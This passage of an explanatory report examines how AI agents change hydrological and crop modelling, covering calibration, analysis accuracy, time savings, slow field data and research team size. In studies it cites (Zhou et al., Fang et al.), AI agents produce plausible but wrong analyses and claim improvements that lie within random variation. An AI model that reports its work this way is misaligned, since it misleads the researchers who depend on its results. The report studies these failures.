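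All three companies have released stronger models since. Li's later work includes GPT-5.5 Pro, but the abstract, *Agentic AI in Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), has no scores. The team also trained a small open model, first on examples of calibration and then by rewarding it for a higher NSE. Its average NSE over the four gauges rose from −0.14 to about 0.2. At the gauge in the table it reached 0.68, lower than the best general models' scores.

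The benchmark probably understates what a modeller with an agent can do, because the agents had so few runs. A single batch in OPTAIN's procedure has five to ten times as many runs as an agent got for a whole gauge. The expert used a statistical sampling program as well as judgement, and an agent can also use such a program for the search. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a flood-forecasting system, the language model interprets the coming storm and finds similar past floods, while a conventional search algorithm does the calibration.

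### Scenario runs

Once a model is calibrated, running scenarios mostly means editing input files and starting jobs, and AI agents can do both. In *Agri-SAGE* (2026), agents run APSIM simulations to support the advice they write for farmers. A person still has to decide which scenarios are worth running and whether they are realistic. For example, a simulation can apply fertiliser on a day when the field would be too wet for a tractor, unless the modeller adds a rule against it.

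Crop models run so quickly that computing time hardly matters, but large climate and ocean models are slow. The new version of the ocean model FESOM2 simulates about 1.3 to 3.5 years per day on 32 computing nodes, depending on the machine, so a 50-year scenario takes two to six weeks. AI can shorten that time only by making the code faster. On detailed grids, Koldunov and colleagues found that one node with graphics processors ran the new version 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast as a conventional node.

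### Analysing the output

An agent that writes its own analysis code can produce a convincing figure from a wrong calculation. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, measured how often this happens. They gave six language models seven tasks on climate-model output, from summarising river gauges to a 23-step comparison of water budgets, and ran each combination four times. The AI either wrote a script from scratch or could only choose which of 24 expert-tested tools to run and in what order.

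| Result of 168 runs | Own script | Tested tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 82% |
| Crashed | 66% | 14% |
| Plausible but wrong | 16% | 5% |
| Obviously wrong | 13% | 0% |

The plausible but wrong results matter most because they can easily go unnoticed. In one, GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean. The figure looked polished, and its values were within 1–2% of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues then gave the AI the error messages so it could repair the crashed runs. When the AI wrote its own scripts, the number of plausible but wrong results rose from 27 to 66, because the repairs fixed the crash but left or added a mistake in the method. When it used the tested tools, the number stayed at 8.

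Checking the work with a second AI is also unreliable, because different models made the same mistakes. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes.

The 5% figure is too low for current agents. The models, some of them small, wrote each script in one attempt without looking at the data, and Zhou and colleagues counted a run as correct only if its numbers matched the reference exactly. HydroMind is a better guide to what agents can do in late 2026 because its agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, could test its code as it worked.

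Fang and colleagues tested a general coding agent on its own, then with a toolkit that records every model run, and then with both the toolkit and a written procedure. The procedure required the agent to decide, before seeing the final results, how large a difference would count as an improvement. When the team recomputed all 84 of the agent's claims, 30% failed this check with the agent on its own, 20% with the toolkit, and 5% with both the toolkit and the procedure.

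In all 13 failed claims, the agent reported one method as better than another when the difference was no larger than random variation. The code had also compared the wrong things in only one of them. The recheck relied on the agent's own code and predictions, so it could have missed earlier errors, for example in preparing the data.

The improvement from 30% to 5% also looks larger than it was. Ten of the 13 failures came from one question, about simulating a river below a dam. On that question, failures fell from 6 of 9 claims to 2 of 5. The overall rate fell further partly because the agent with the procedure made many more claims on the other questions, where few failed. Fang and colleagues also tested their own product, with one run per question in each set-up. Still, a rule about what counts as an improvement takes little effort to write, and a person can check in minutes whether the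 agent wrote one.

### How much time AI saves

Most of these studies test whether the AI's work was correct, but few measure how much time it saved. HyDROS (2025), the University of Oklahoma group behind AQUAH, announced that set-up work that took experts days now takes minutes. Zhou and colleagues write that a prompt of 50 to 100 words replaces hours of scripting. Neither group timed people doing the same job with and without AI.

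The best-known controlled trial comes from software development, not modelling. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published it in 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

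METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

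Both trials used AI older than the agents that translated FESOM2, so their results are weak evidence of how much time AI saves in late 2026. The gap between people's perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust a modeller's own estimate of the time saved. The trials also timed people working on short tasks, whereas an agent can work overnight, so the elapsed time for its work depends on how long it runs and how soon somebody looks at the result.

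The FESOM2 port, which took weeks instead of years, suggests that AI can make coding at least ten times faster, as the maize example assumes. The evidence is weaker for calibration and analysis, because the AI's output was quick but often needed correcting. Nobody has timed a whole modelling project with and without current AI agents.

### Why a good fit can come from the wrong parameters

A calibrated model can match the observations for the wrong reasons, because several different sets of parameters can fit the same data about equally well. Hydrologists call this equifinality. In CREST, more paved ground raises flood peaks, and soil that stores more water lowers them. If the calibration sets both paved area and soil storage too high, the errors can cancel at the gauge without lowering the NSE.

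Wrong parameters matter when the team uses the model to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the maize team had measured only the fertiliser it applied and the nitrogen in the crop and soil, and found 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare unaccounted for. One version of the model sends 40 kilograms into the groundwater and 10 into the air, and another does the reverse. Both match every measurement. If applying fertiliser later halves the loss to groundwater and leaves the loss to the air unchanged, the first version predicts that total losses will fall by 20 kilograms and the second by 5. Measuring the nitrate in water that drains below the roots could show which version is right, but faster calibration could not, because it would only find more versions that fit the same measurements.

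Even a long record covers only a small share of the possible combinations of conditions that affect a river. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether hydrological models obey the laws of physics, includes a calculation based on 14,610 daily observations, or 40 years. If each condition, such as rainfall, temperature or soil moisture, is divided into ten ranges, five conditions give 100,000 combinations, and the 40-year record can cover at most 15% of them. With six conditions, the limit is 1.5%. A model that fits the record may therefore fail in a climate or flood that the record does not contain, and scenarios often involve such conditions.

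The same problem affects models that leave out the physics. In *HydroAIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work without human help to build neural networks that predict river flow, and the networks did about as well as a standard process-based model. This saves work in forecasting, but it gives little evidence about whether the networks would be right after a change in land use.

Researchers can test whether an agent finds the true parameter values only when they know those values, which they don't for a real field. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make discoveries, therefore simulates river flow in a catchment using chosen values for 15 parameters. It adds noise to the flow data to imitate measurement error, then compares the agent's answer with the chosen values.

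Fast computing helps a team find out how uncertain its model is. Once the team has many parameter combinations that fit the data, it can look for the measurement whose predicted value varies most among them. For the two versions of the maize model, that would be nitrate below the roots.

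## Why field data arrive slowly

To measure the nitrate below the roots, the maize team has to collect the water that drains through the soil while a crop is growing. However fast it plans the measurement, the team still has to wait for the maize to grow and for rain to wash the nitrate down.

### One harvest a year

Some rice farmers in warm, irrigated regions harvest two or three times a year, but most grain fields in cooler climates give one main harvest. A failed season there delays a project by a year. The Nebraska wheat team lost its third crop to drought and pests and could not have replaced it before the following summer.

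Crop rotation makes the wait for field data longer. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have grown maize, soybeans and wheat in turn since 1989, so each crop comes up about every third year. In *Long-term research avoids spurious and misleading trends in sustainability attributes of no-till*, Cusser, Bahlai and colleagues used the first 29 years of this experiment to compare ploughed fields with "no-till" fields, where farmers plant straight into the remains of the last crop. Those 29 years included only about ten maize harvests.

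The difference in yield also varied from year to year. The no-till maize yielded 3.57 tonnes per hectare less than the ploughed maize in 1999 and 2.91 tonnes more in 2008. Over the whole period, it yielded an average of 0.68 tonnes more. A trial run only in 1999 would have shown a loss instead of a gain, and one run only in 2008 would have overstated the gain fourfold.

### Why extra plots do not replace extra years

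It might seem that a team in a hurry could plant many more plots in a single year. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this helps so little. Suppose that applying fertiliser later saves 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in an average year. Because of the weather, the saving varies from year to year with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6 kilograms. The soil varies too, so a comparison of two neighbouring plots, one fertilised early and one late, is typically off by another 8 kilograms. If the team runs *r* pairs of plots in each of *n* years, the typical error of its estimate is:

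error = √(6²/*n* + 8²/(*n* × *r*))

Extra plots shrink only the second term, while extra years shrink both.

| Seasons | Pairs of plots per season | Pairs in total | Typical error (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.6 |

Eight pairs over two seasons give a better estimate than a hundred pairs in one, because the error from a single season is at least 6 kilograms however many plots are used. Dropping one of the maize project's two seasons would save 12 months, but in this example it would raise the error from 5.1 to 7.2 kilograms.

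Data from a single season also make a result look more accurate than it is. A team with 16 pairs would estimate its error from the scatter between the pairs, which gives 8/√16 = 2 kilograms. The real error is 6.3 kilograms, because all 16 pairs had the same weather and the scatter between them therefore misses the variation between seasons.

Arief, DeLacy and Basford analysed Monsanto's North American maize breeding programme and found that the largest sources of variation were differences in how varieties responded to particular years and to particular combinations of year and place. Analyses of a single year overestimated the lasting differences between varieties, because a variety that suited that year's weather seemed better in general than it was.

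Adding sites helps more than adding plots at the same site, because a shower that misses one farm may reach another. But a regional drought affects every site at once, so trials also need to run for more than one year. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, recommends running variety trials at no fewer than six or seven sites for two or preferably three years.

### Wet years, dry years and rare floods

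A modeller needs contrasting years as well as a good average, because a model calibrated only in dry years has had no test of how it handles heavy drainage. Suppose the maize team wants at least one wet season and one dry season, each of a kind that occurs about one year in five. If the years are independent, the chance that *n* years include both is:

1 − 2 × 0.8^*n* + 0.6^*n*

The middle term removes the cases with no wet year and the cases with no dry year. The last term adds back the cases with neither, which the middle term removed twice. Two seasons have an 8% chance of including both a wet and a dry year, five seasons have 42%, and ten have 79%.

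Researchers can reproduce the rainfall of a wet or dry year within one season by irrigating some plots and keeping rain off others with shelters. These methods do not reproduce the heat and dry air that usually come with a drought.

Researchers who need measurements of an extreme river flood have to wait for one to happen. A flood that occurs on average once in a hundred years has a 3% chance of occurring during a three-year project. The US Geological Survey has peak-flow measurements from 1942 to 2025 for one of its older river gauges. Even a complete record of those 84 years would have a 43% chance of containing no such flood.

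### Changes that take the soil a decade

Farmers care about soil carbon because it helps soil hold water and nutrients, and climate researchers care because carbon in the soil is not in the air. Soil carbon changes slowly compared with the amount already there. If a field holds 40 tonnes of carbon per hectare and a new practice adds 0.2 tonnes a year, the stock grows by 0.5% a year. A team that can reliably detect only changes of 5% or more has to wait ten years to see the effect.

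Those round numbers are realistic for grain land in dry regions. Western Australia's agriculture department reports in *How do I measure and interpret soil organic carbon results?* that typical grain systems there add less than 0.2 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, and that a significant change takes more than ten years to detect.

Taking more soil samples shortens this wait, up to a point, because averaging many cores reduces the effect of differences between them. *How long before a change in soil organic carbon can be detected* uses a soil model to estimate this effect for experiments that enrich the air above a field with carbon dioxide, so that the plants put up to 20–25% more carbon into the soil. With about 100 samples, the most that is practical in most experiments, the change would become detectable after about 6 to 10 years. Field experiments usually take 10 to 20 samples.

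Sampling soil more often can add little information about long-term trends. Harbo, Lama and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sampling frequency for the observed dynamics of SOC content*, examined 30 years of Danish soil records and found that sampling once a decade revealed the long-term trend in carbon content as well as more frequent sampling did, because the carbon content varied so much from year to year.

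### Broadbalk and Kellogg

The oldest continuing field experiment is Broadbalk, at Rothamsted in southern England. The fertiliser maker John Bennet Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert first sowed it with wheat in the autumn of 1843, and researchers have grown wheat on all or part of it every year since. Long strips of the field receive different treatments, including no fertiliser, various mineral fertilisers, and 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare a year.

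Manure has more than doubled the organic matter in the top 23 centimetres of soil in the Broadbalk experiment, according to Rothamsted's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment* (2024). Most of the rise came in the early years. It then slowed as the soil began to lose nearly as much carbon as it gained. A ten-year trial would have recorded only the fast rise, and extrapolating from it would have predicted far too much carbon. Researchers used data from Broadbalk and other long experiments to build and test RothC, a computer model of soil carbon that more than 3,600 scientists now use. RothC runs quickly, but its developers could test its long-run behaviour only because others had kept the experiments going.

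Broadbalk is also relevant to the maize team's question. Some nitrogen drains even from strips that get no fertiliser. The losses are greatest where farm staff apply more than 200 kilograms of fertiliser nitrogen per hectare, or spread manure every autumn. The manure releases nitrogen through the winter, when the wheat cannot use it.

The Broadbalk experiment predates modern statistics. In *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, Poulton, Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that Lawes and Gilbert neither repeated the treatments nor assigned them to strips at random, which limits what statistical tests can show. Poulton and colleagues still trust the main findings because the strips are so large.

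The Kellogg experiment has six repetitions of each treatment, so Cusser and colleagues could test what a shorter study would have found. They took nearly 380 runs of consecutive years, from three years long to the full 29, and analysed each as if it were a separate experiment. Among the runs shorter than ten years, 45 showed a statistically significant trend in yield, and nine of those trends pointed the opposite way from the 29-year trend. For soil moisture, 11 of 35 significant trends did. The team calculated that an experiment would need at least 19 years to detect the effect of no-till on yield, and 25 for soil moisture. Even records from 1991 to 2017 showed no consistent effect on nitrous oxide, a gas that carries nitrogen from the soil into the air.

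These figures come from overlapping runs at one site, so they are not equivalent to hundreds of independent studies. Some of the short runs counted as wrong may have been right about their own period, because no-till did lose money at first and took 13 years to pay back its costs. The maize team does not necessarily need 19 years of data, because ploughing changes the soil slowly, while the timing of fertiliser acts within a season. The team's main problem is that the weather varies between seasons.

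Cusser and colleagues concede that more plots might have reduced the number of misleading results, but not revealed effects that take years to build up. One of them, Nick Haddad, said in No-Till Farmer's *No-Till Increases Crop Yields, Environmental Gains Over Long Haul* that a grant typically lasts "maybe five years".

### Collecting the measurements

Taking measurements during the season is also slow work. To track soil moisture in the two Kellogg treatments, staff sampled five points in each of six blocks per treatment, or 60 samples, every month that the ground was not frozen. They weighed the soil, dried it for 48 hours and weighed it again. To measure nitrous oxide, they closed a lid over a metal ring in the ground and drew off air four times in two hours. With eight rings, one day of sampling produced 32 vials for the laboratory. They sampled the gas at intervals of a week to a month,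 so they could miss a burst after heavy rain.

Plots themselves are fairly cheap. A variety trial with 30 entries, ten sites and four repetitions costs about $48,000 to $60,000, or $40 to $50 a plot. At that price, the hundred pairs of plots in the table above would cost $8,000 to $10,000, not including nitrogen measurements.

Field records have gaps. Flux towers, which measure the exchange of gases between a field and the air many times a second, lose readings when rain wets their sensors or the night air is too still. Kellogg has no nitrous oxide data for 1995. Starting an experiment also disturbs the soil, and Cusser and colleagues warn that the first years of data may not represent how the field normally behaves.

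The team also needs the same piece of land for as long as the experiment runs. When the Lawes family decided to sell the Rothamsted estate in 1934, the trust that oversaw the research had to raise money from the public to buy the land where its experiments were running.

### Data that somebody already has

A team can avoid waiting for new measurements if somebody else has already made them, but getting and understanding existing data can also take a long time. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), Channing and Ghosh, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, blame incompatible formats, a lack of shared standards and scientists who hoard their data. They argue that universities rarely reward the tedious work of cleaning up a dataset, although a good dataset can stay useful for decades and most AI models are soon out of date.

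Two agricultural research sites, Kellogg and Rothamsted, do share their records. Even so, Rothamsted's staff have spent more than 30 years entering the data collected since 1843 into an electronic database.

Old records are also easy to misread without the notes that explain them. In Broadbalk's records, the year normally means the year of harvest, so an analyst who took it for the year of sowing would match every crop with the wrong year's weather. The analyst would also need to know that staff merged two strips into one in 1894, and that between 1926 and 1967 they rested parts of the field in turn and gave the resting parts no fertiliser or manure. Kellogg's nitrous oxide figures give only the weight of the nitrogen in the gas, so a modeller who compares them with figures for the whole gas will be off by a factor of 1.57. An AI agent can quickly read all the documentation and convert formats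 and units, but faster reading will not recover the variety a farmer planted or the depth of a soil core if nobody wrote it down.

Farm records are often thin. *Agent-Based Post-Hoc Correction of Agricultural Yield Forecasts* (Beddows, Durrant and Leontidis, 2026) describes a typical British strawberry farm's data as a few years of weekly yields, basic facts about each plot, and weather data from elsewhere. Growers cannot go back and improve the records of past years. Using a commercial supplier's records from 123 plots on 16 farms, the team had an AI agent correct the yield forecasts of an ordinary statistical model, for instance by rejecting a harvest forecast for a time before the plants had flowered. The average error fell by 20% to 28%, depending on the model. So AI can get more out of poor records, but this study improved forecasts for farms like those in the data and did not show what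 a new farming practice would do.

Those strawberry records belong to a company, so other researchers cannot simply download them. Farmers have reasons to keep such data private, since yields and fertiliser use reveal a lot about a business and possibly about its pollution. In the United States, the 2008 Farm Bill restricts the agriculture department from releasing what individual farmers report about their land and operations. Beddows and colleagues could use the department's public maize data, but those cover whole states.

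### Cuts to monitoring in the United States

Long records continue only while somebody pays for them, and several in the United States have come under threat. USGS's *Endangered, Discontinued and Rescued Streamgages Mapper* shows river gauges that the agency has closed or may close for lack of money or staff. In July 2024 USGS told Montana that it would have to stop operating eight of 11 listed gauges by the end of the year, according to Montana DNRC's *MT Stream Gage Program Annual Report 2025* (2025).

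In March 2026 a coalition of water managers, utilities and conservation groups wrote to Congress that USGS had lost 25–30% of the scientists and technicians who run its river gauges (*Coalition Support for the USGS Streamgage Program*, 2026). The letter asked for funding, so its signatories had a reason to stress the damage. Their main argument is still sound, because nobody can go back and measure a river's flow in a year when the gauge was off.

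In another cut, the National Science Foundation began in June 2026 to remove the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a network of more than 900 instruments that it had planned to run for three decades from 2016. The Daily World's *Trump admin abandons plans to remove ocean monitoring system* (2026) reported that the agency stopped within weeks, after members of both parties in Congress protested, and promised to reinstall the instruments it had removed.

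The US Department of Agriculture planned to close the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center in Maryland in October 2026 and move its scientists elsewhere. The department's Forest Service had considered closing 57 research sites and decided to close 23. Its associate chief said no ongoing science would end, according to the Associated Press' *US Forest Service closing 23 research facilities as part of reorganization* (2026).

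On 13 October a federal court in California halted the whole reorganisation, holding that the spending laws barred the department from using its funds this way (National Law Review, *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization*, 2026). The halt may be temporary, because Congress can decide in December whether to extend those restrictions. Some of the damage came before the ruling. Manan Sharma, who had studied food safety at Beltsville for more than two decades, took a private-sector job and told KBIA that the research "feels incomplete" (*This USDA lab has studied threats to food and farms for decades*, 2026).

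### What can shorten the wait

Satellite archives go back decades, so they come closest to giving a team extra years of data without the wait. The maize team could look up how green its field was in past summers and see which seasons suffered from drought. But satellites measure light, and researchers need samples of cut and weighed plants to convert that into leaf area or yield. Satellites also cannot detect nitrate below the roots, and they cannot see crops through clouds or through the polytunnels that cover 95% of British strawberries.

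Soil sensors take readings every few minutes, which saves field visits and catches the burst of nitrogen after a storm that a monthly sample would miss. But they can drift, and their readings depend on soil type, so a technician still has to check them against oven-dried soil samples.

Drones and field robots speed up measurement of the plants themselves. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, runs more than 150 breeding stations, where staff used to make millions of observations by hand. In *The digital transformation of agricultural research is already underway*, Dhulipala, who leads this programme, describes how CGIAR researchers now use drones, phones mounted on carts and AI that interprets the images, with common data standards across nine centres. Dhulipala gives no figures for the time saved. People still have to score or weigh some of the plants to train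 the AI and detect its errors. These tools reduce working time and the weeks needed after each sampling date, but they don't make the crop grow faster.

Speed breeding makes plants grow faster by keeping them under lamps for up to 22 hours a day. Breeders can raise as many as six generations of spring wheat in a year this way, which shortens the development of new varieties by years. But a plant in a small pot under lamps does not show how a variety will yield in a field, so breeders still run field trials over several seasons. The method does not help with a study of how nitrogen leaves a real field in real weather, like the maize project.

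Researchers can use old samples to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the samples were collected. Rothamsted has kept grain and straw from every Broadbalk harvest since 1844. Researchers extracted the DNA of two wheat pathogens from the straw and found that the balance between them had shifted along with Britain's sulphur dioxide emissions, which no new experiment could have shown. For the maize team, Kellogg's records would supply many seasons of crop and gas data at once. But the records come from different soil and from fields fertilised according to standard advice, so the team would still need its own measurements of late fertilising.

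AI can also choose which experiments to run, by looking for the trial for which plausible versions of a model make the most different predictions. The result rules out some versions, and the process repeats. This cycle can run hundreds of times a year in a chemistry laboratory that gets results within a day, but only once a year in a maize field. The maize team would have one chance to adjust its plan, in the winter between its two seasons.

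The method can still save a lot of fieldwork. The team could use it to identify which plots add no useful information, which days to sample, and which sites differ most in soil and rainfall, so that one season covers more conditions. The calculation above suggests that it will cut the number of plots more than the number of years. The trials it selects provide the ground truth, so they need to be measured as carefully as any others.

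### Why weather forecasting moved faster

AI can advance quickly when the data already exist, as it has in weather forecasting. Channing and Ghosh cite Google's NeuralGCM, which matches the 10-to-15-day forecasts of traditional models with far less computing. Such systems are trained mostly on ERA5, an hourly record of the world's weather since 1940. European forecasters made it by running one modern weather model over all the old observations, which gave consistent data with no gaps. GraphCast, a forecasting system from Google DeepMind, was trained on 39 years of ERA5 data.

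Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. A ten-day forecast issued on 1 December can be checked in full by 11 December. A centre that issues two a day collects 3,650 tests in five years, while a maize trial gives five harvests. The tests are not independent, because one day's weather resembles the next, but they cover every season and most kinds of ordinary weather many times.

Channing and Ghosh list what makes a scientific problem suitable for AI, including systematic data, a clear measure of success, repeatable procedures and good simulators. Weather forecasting had all of these before AI systems arrived. Weather services had been building stations, balloons and satellites for generations, so AI developers did not have to wait for the data.

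AI's advantage shrinks for rare events and new climates. AI models have about as few records of hundred-year floods to learn from as hydrologists do. According to Channing and Ghosh, standard training tends to miss the least likely events, and a system trained only on past data can fail badly in conditions those data don't cover.

Nitrate leaching has no equivalent of ERA5, the global weather dataset. To build one, researchers would need drainage measurements made in the same way for decades, on many soils and under many crops. The Broadbalk drainage record, which Rothamsted began in the 1870s, covers only one field.

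## Team size and the attention of project leaders

A project that collects its own field data needs a wider range of skills than one that uses existing records. In the maize project, a technician takes the soil cores and collects the drainage water, an agronomist manages the plots, a modeller runs APSIM, and the project leader decides what to measure and interprets the results. Each may be the only person on the team who can do their job.

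Contribution statements in published papers give a rough idea of how teams divide the work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses the statements from 117,211 papers in PLOS ONE, a journal that covers fields from medicine to environmental science. Papers from 2024 and 2025 had 6.2 authors on average. About four worked on the experiments or analysis, and two or three on data or code.

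A modelling team also depends on outsiders who maintain the model. Few of APSIM's thousands of users ever change its code. If a team writes a prototype of a process the model lacks, somebody who knows the rest of the program has to review and test it before it enters the official release. Only one or two people may be able to do this for a given part of a model, such as its nitrogen routines.

### When a specialist is busy or leaves

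Projects that share a specialist have to wait for each other. If requests arrive at random and the specialist handles them one at a time, the simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before work on a request starts:

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average length of a task

*u* is the share of time that the specialist is busy. If a task takes two days on average, the wait is two days when the specialist is busy half the time, eight days at 80%, and 18 days at 90%. At 90%, a two-day task therefore takes 20 days, including the wait.

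Suppose AI cuts the average task, including the specialist's checking, to a fifth of a day. If the number of requests stays the same, the specialist goes from being busy 90% of the time to 9%, and the queue almost disappears. If the group uses the free time to take on ten times as many requests, the specialist is busy 90% of the time again and the average wait is 1.8 days.

Projects can also stall when specialists leave. If the maize project depends on three people, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within four years is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If a modeller leaves in month 30, in the middle of the technical work, the project stops until a successor is hired and learns how the model is set up, and hiring can take months. AI that shortens the technical work from 14 months to 1.4 also makes it less likely that a specialist leaves during that work.

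Bianchini and Coroama argue that language models make it easier to pass work between people, because they can explain code and summarise the choices in an analysis. But a successor also needs to know why the modeller left out a plot or fixed a parameter at an unusual value, and an agent can explain that only if somebody wrote down the reason.

### Brooks's law

A group could avoid both problems by employing more people, but only up to a point. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim programmers call Brooks's law. People who would otherwise be finishing the work have to train the newcomers, and somebody has to divide the work again.

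In a team of *n* people, up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs may need to coordinate, which is 6 pairs for four people, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. These figures are upper limits because, although two modellers who change the same soil parameters have to talk, two technicians sampling different plots have little to discuss.

Liang combines this cost with the effect of AI. If people share the work equally, and each of them has to coordinate with all the others, the time a team needs is roughly

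time = *W*/*n* + *k* × *n*

The best team size is √(*W*/*k*), where *W* is the work left for people and *k* is the coordination time that each additional teammate adds for everyone. In Liang's example without AI, *W* is 5,000 and *k* is 0.5, so the best team has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. AI that makes everyone ten times as productive cuts *W* to 500. It also triples *k*, because each person now produces ten times as much output, which the others have to combine with their own. The best team then has 18 people and finishes in 55 units, only 1.8 times as fast. If all 100 people stayed, they would need 155 units, which is longer than they needed without AI.

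Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. They show how a tenfold gain for each person can become a much smaller gain for a team. A team of four modellers is too small to lose much this way.

### What AI agents save and what they cost

Adding agents to a team avoids several of the difficulties of adding people. The team doesn't have to recruit agents, agents don't resign, and ten of them can run at once. Agents working on the same task can also read each other's files, so the number of conversations between people doesn't have to grow with the number of agents.

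A person has to tell AI agents what to do and check whether they did it. Liang divides this effort into four parts: splitting up the task, specifying what the person wants, checking the output and correcting mistakes. All four grow with the size of the task. In Liang's simulation, 30% of the decisions in a task need a person's input, and specifying one decision takes one unit of effort. An ordinary agent requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision in the task, and a better one that catches most of its own errors requires 0.36. The better agent cuts the effort by more than half, but doubling the length of the task still doubles the effort.

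How often a person has to check an agent's work depends on how reliable the agent is at each step. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error 0.6% of the time. For an 80% chance that all the steps between two checks are correct, a person has to check every four steps. At 99% reliability, every 22 steps is enough. When agents translated the plant-canopy model, automatic tests against the old code's output replaced many of these human checks.

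Most new analyses have no earlier output to test against, so people who understand the project, often the leader, have to check them. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams did research with AI under deadline pressure. Judging by the teams' logs and reflections, AI seemed to produce material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Members also worked in private sessions with their AI tools, which made it harder for the others to understand what they had done. The pilot did not measure the quality of the research, so these are only possible explanations for why a team might gain less from AI than its members do individually. A team of four modellers has six pairs of people, and giving each modeller an agent leaves that number unchanged but gives each pair more work to discuss.

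### A laboratory that grows before it shrinks

These costs concern a team with a fixed amount of work, but a leader who can get work done more cheaply may decide to do more of it. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, models how this affects the number of people on the team.

In the model, a laboratory combines the leader's judgement with execution, which is everything the other members do, such as coding, sampling and running experiments:

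output = *C*^(1 − *β*) × *X*^*β*

*C* is the leader's judgement and *X* is the amount of execution. The leader has a fixed amount of attention, so the more work the laboratory takes on, the less attention each piece gets. *β* (beta) sets how strongly this affects output. With *β* = 0.6, Fourie's benchmark, doubling execution raises output by only 52%.

AI does a share *s* of the execution tasks and people do the rest. If a task costs a tenth as much when AI does it (*r* = 0.10), a unit of execution costs 1 − 0.9*s* times as much as before. The laboratory expands until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. With *β* = 0.6, the amount of execution then grows with the 2.5th power of 1/(unit cost). The number of team members is the amount of execution multiplied by the share that people still do, 1 − *s*.

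Here is what these formulas give for a laboratory that starts with four members besides the leader:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Cost of a unit of execution | Amount of execution | Team members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 | 19 |
| 92.6% | 0.17 | 88 | 26 |
| 98% | 0.12 | 209 | 17 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

At 50% automation, people do half of each unit of work, but the laboratory takes on 4.5 times as much work, so the team more than doubles. Between 92.6% and 98%, the amount of work grows 2.4-fold while the share that people do falls to about a quarter of its previous level, so the team shrinks. At 100%, one researcher directs machines that do everything else. Fourie proves that, at fixed prices, team size rises at most once and falls at most once for any parameter values.

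The direction of these changes is more credible than their size, because no leader could oversee 88 times as much work and still judge it properly. The model also leaves out funding limits and the added coordination work behind Brooks's law, and it assumes that work done by AI needs no more of the leader's attention than work done by people. Including these factors would make the rise much smaller.

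### Why teams that do fieldwork would keep their people

In some research, people have to do part of the execution however good the software becomes. Fourie calls this share φ (phi). AI can then never do more than 1 − φ of the tasks, and a team starts to shrink only if AI's share can pass the peak at 92.6%. This requires φ to be below

φ* = *r*(1 − *β*) / (*β*(1 − *r*)) = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.074

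If people have to do 20% of the tasks, AI can do at most 80%, so the laboratory in the table would grow to 19 members and stay at that size.

Cheaper AI makes shrinking less likely. If an AI task cost a twentieth of a person's task instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall to 0.035, because the laboratory would expand even more. When Fourie varied *β* and *r* in simulations, 90% of the thresholds lay between 0.028 and 0.249.

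Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts from 30 disciplines to see which disciplines might fall below the threshold. A paper got 0 for theory, simulation, software or existing data, 1 for laboratory, field or clinical work, and 0.5 for a mixture. Only seven disciplines averaged less than 0.074, among them algebra, statistics and political science. Geology, ecology, insect science and plant science scored far higher. The scores reflect how much of a discipline's research is physical, which only approximates the share of tasks that people must do. But the field sciences scored so high that a better measure would probably still put them above the threshold.

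The maize project would score 0.5, so the model gives no reason to expect its laboratory to shrink. A river-modelling study that uses existing gauge records would score 0, and its team could shrink if AI took over nearly all the computer work, though it might not if some of that work needs human judgement. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect such judgement to remain hard for AI for about ten years, but this is an assumption of their model, not a finding.

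Fourie's result applies to a whole laboratory, and the model does not determine how its members divide themselves among projects. A field-based group could keep growing while fewer people work on each study. A larger laboratory may also run more trials at once without finishing any of them sooner.

### The test on preprints

If the model is right, teams should at first grow faster where research is less physical, because AI can take over more of the work there. Fourie tested this on 2,279 research leaders and the 36,186 preprints they posted on thirteen servers. Fourie scored how physical each leader's work was, using abstracts from before 2020, and compared how the number of authors per preprint changed as AI improved.

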